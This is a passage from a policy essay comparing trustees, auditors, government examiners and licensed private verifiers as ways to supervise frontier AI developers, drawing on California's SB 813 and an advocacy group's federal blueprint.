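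American nuclear regulators also base inspectors at power plants, but supporters of resident AI examiners rely mainly on banking, an imperfect comparison. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, who study the history of bank supervision, argue that examiners represent a government that has essentially guaranteed the resilience of the financial system. This gives the government a reason to help manage banks' risks, but AI developers have no comparable guarantee. *Who Can Say No?* adds that bank supervision works less well across borders, which AI models cross easily.

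Bank examiners can also fail. Their strong powers are of little use if they miss a problem or hesitate to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank collapsed in the spring of 2023, in three of the four largest bank failures in American history. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, recalls that the failures produced at least apparent agreement among people who usually disagree about bank regulation. Much of the blame fell on the supervisors.

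Wills expects similar difficulties at AI companies, especially because developers can offer examiners far higher salaries than the government can. Examiners might also use their discretion arbitrarily, or attract hackers who want the secrets they hold. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where the goal is important enough to justify giving officials so much discretion and no other kind of regulation could achieve it.

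The worry about arbitrary decisions has a basis in current practice. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models without specifying its criteria. Examiners working under published rules might make such decisions more predictable, and would at least give officials better evidence.

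### Private verifiers with a licence

Under licensing, private organisations check AI companies, and the government decides which organisations are qualified to do so. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for the idea, calls them independent verification organizations and says they would be led by experts and verify whether AI systems meet safety standards. These organisations could pay higher salaries than a government agency and change their methods without waiting for a new law.

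#### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, but in a much weaker form than its early drafts (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). In an early version, the attorney general would have approved private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side could show otherwise.

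That presumption, which legislators removed, would have given developers equally strong reasons to hire a verifier and to look for a lenient one. The final law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating verifiers, with help from working groups on standards. Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The law's official summary lists no duty for developers to hire a verifier.

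The bill's sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent safety assessments (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). It may well produce useful standards and a list of qualified organisations, but it doesn't give those organisations any promises to enforce or the right to enter an AI company.

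Other American proposals are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a feasibility study, and a bill introduced in Ohio would let the attorney general license verifiers after reviewing their staff, funding and independence. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the draft federal Great American AI Act would go further than California by requiring large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers for their audits.

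#### The ARI blueprint

In its blueprint, ARI proposes starting with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for private verifiers today. Federal teams would test models, and a separate team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, would examine each company's safety practices. The two approaches would catch different failures. Tests might show that a model had crossed a threshold and the company had not responded, while examiners might find that the company had never run its own tests.

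Private verifiers would take over some of this work in three phases, moving from one to the next only in areas of risk where the government had certified that enough qualified verifiers existed:

1. The government carries out every examination.
2. The government and a verifier that the developer chooses both examine the company.
3. Two verifiers examine the company. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

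Private verifiers would check only whether a company followed its safety framework. The government would always decide whether the framework was good enough, impose any penalties and do some of the examinations itself.

ARI includes several of the protections that worked in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator runs, and a marked difference between two examinations would lead to a review. ARI would also cap the share of its revenue a verifier could earn from one developer, and rotate both verifiers and government teams.

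The last phase would need many experts. The blueprint covers five areas of risk, so each developer would undergo ten examinations per cycle, although one organisation could handle several areas. ARI accepts that there may never be enough verifiers and designed the system to work without them. Without them, however, the government would have to hire from the same small group of people, and Wills's point about salaries would apply.

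### The four arrangements compared

The table uses the European model for trustees, SB 315 for auditors, Wills's proposal for examiners, and the last phase of ARI's blueprint for licensed verifiers.

| | Trustee | Yearly auditor | Government examiner | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Reports suspected breaches to an authority | Reports to the company, and the attorney general can sue | Can require changes and delay releases | Reports on compliance, and the government imposes penalties |
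| Who selects | The company proposes and the authority approves | The company | The government | The company chooses one and the government assigns another |
| Who pays | The company | The company, whatever the findings | Usually the government, or the industry through fees | Companies, through a fund that the regulator runs |
| Continuity | Until the company has carried out its promises | One audit a year | Permanent | Repeated examinations, with rotation |
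| Technical skill | Often a generalist who hires experts | Must have worked with frontier safety experts | Depends on government hiring | The government accredits it for each area of risk |
| Publicity | Usually confidential | The company publishes a redacted report | Mostly confidential in banking | The blueprint sets no rule for publishing reports |
| Fit with one company's promises | Very good | Good for promises in the framework, which the company can change | Fair, since examiners can make their own demands | Good for promises in the framework, but not for a separate settlement |

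### When a trustee is the better choice

A trustee is most useful after a settlement, when one company has made specific promises for a limited time. Suppose an attorney general finds that a developer's AI agents ran without monitoring, and the developer agrees to monitor all of them within six months and keep complete logs for two years. A trustee could start within weeks, with a mandate written for those two promises, and leave when the two years ended.

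An auditor who visits once a year could arrive many months after the developer missed its deadline. A government examiner could do the job well, but no legislature would create an inspectorate to supervise one settlement. If examiners already worked at the company, the attorney general might not need a trustee.

Trustees are a poor way to set standards for a whole industry. A company gets a trustee only when an authority has some leverage over it, so a careless developer that had avoided legal trouble would have no trustee, while a more careful rival might have to pay for one. Trustees at five companies would also work from five different mandates. One mandate might count a request from an AI agent as "internal use" and another might not, which would make the trustees' findings hard to compare. ARI's proposed regulator would apply the same minimum standards to every large developer and raise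 them as examiners learned what worked.

If a promise has no natural end, a settlement could require the company to add it to its safety framework when the trustee leaves, so that the yearly auditor takes over checking it. The settlement would also have to bar the company from deleting the promise without the authority's permission.

*Who Can Say No?* describes contracts with AI companies as a way to build expertise while legislators write the law. Trusteeships could serve the same purpose, provided the authority kept the trustee's methods and trained its own staff to use them.

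### Embedded evaluators as the trustee's experts

For technical expertise, a trustee could hire the evaluators who already work inside AI companies. ING did something similar when it brought in S-RM to study Google's systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise, and Illinois's law lets auditors contract with safety experts instead of employing them.

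An accounting or law firm could run the trusteeship, keep the records and deal with the authority, while METR or Apollo Research tested models and interpreted the results. The firm would get evaluators who already know the company's systems. The evaluators could get around the company's control of their findings, because the trustee could pass these to an authority in full.

But the evaluators' existing contracts could restrict what they disclose. Apollo and Transluce, for example, accepted limits on what they may publish about OpenAI. The settlement should require the company to waive any such limits on what evaluators may tell the trustee and the authority. The evaluators would also need a separate contract with the trustee, so that the company could not end that work by cancelling its own agreement with them.

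An evaluator might also have to judge its own earlier advice to the company. The trustee could assign any such judgment to a different evaluator and require all evaluators to disclose their earlier advice.

A generalist trustee would still have trouble telling whether its expert was right. If the trustee only forwarded the expert's conclusions, the authority would be relying on the expert's independence rather than the trustee's. The trustee should therefore ask the expert to set out the evidence for each conclusion, what would have changed that conclusion, and which tests the company refused to allow.
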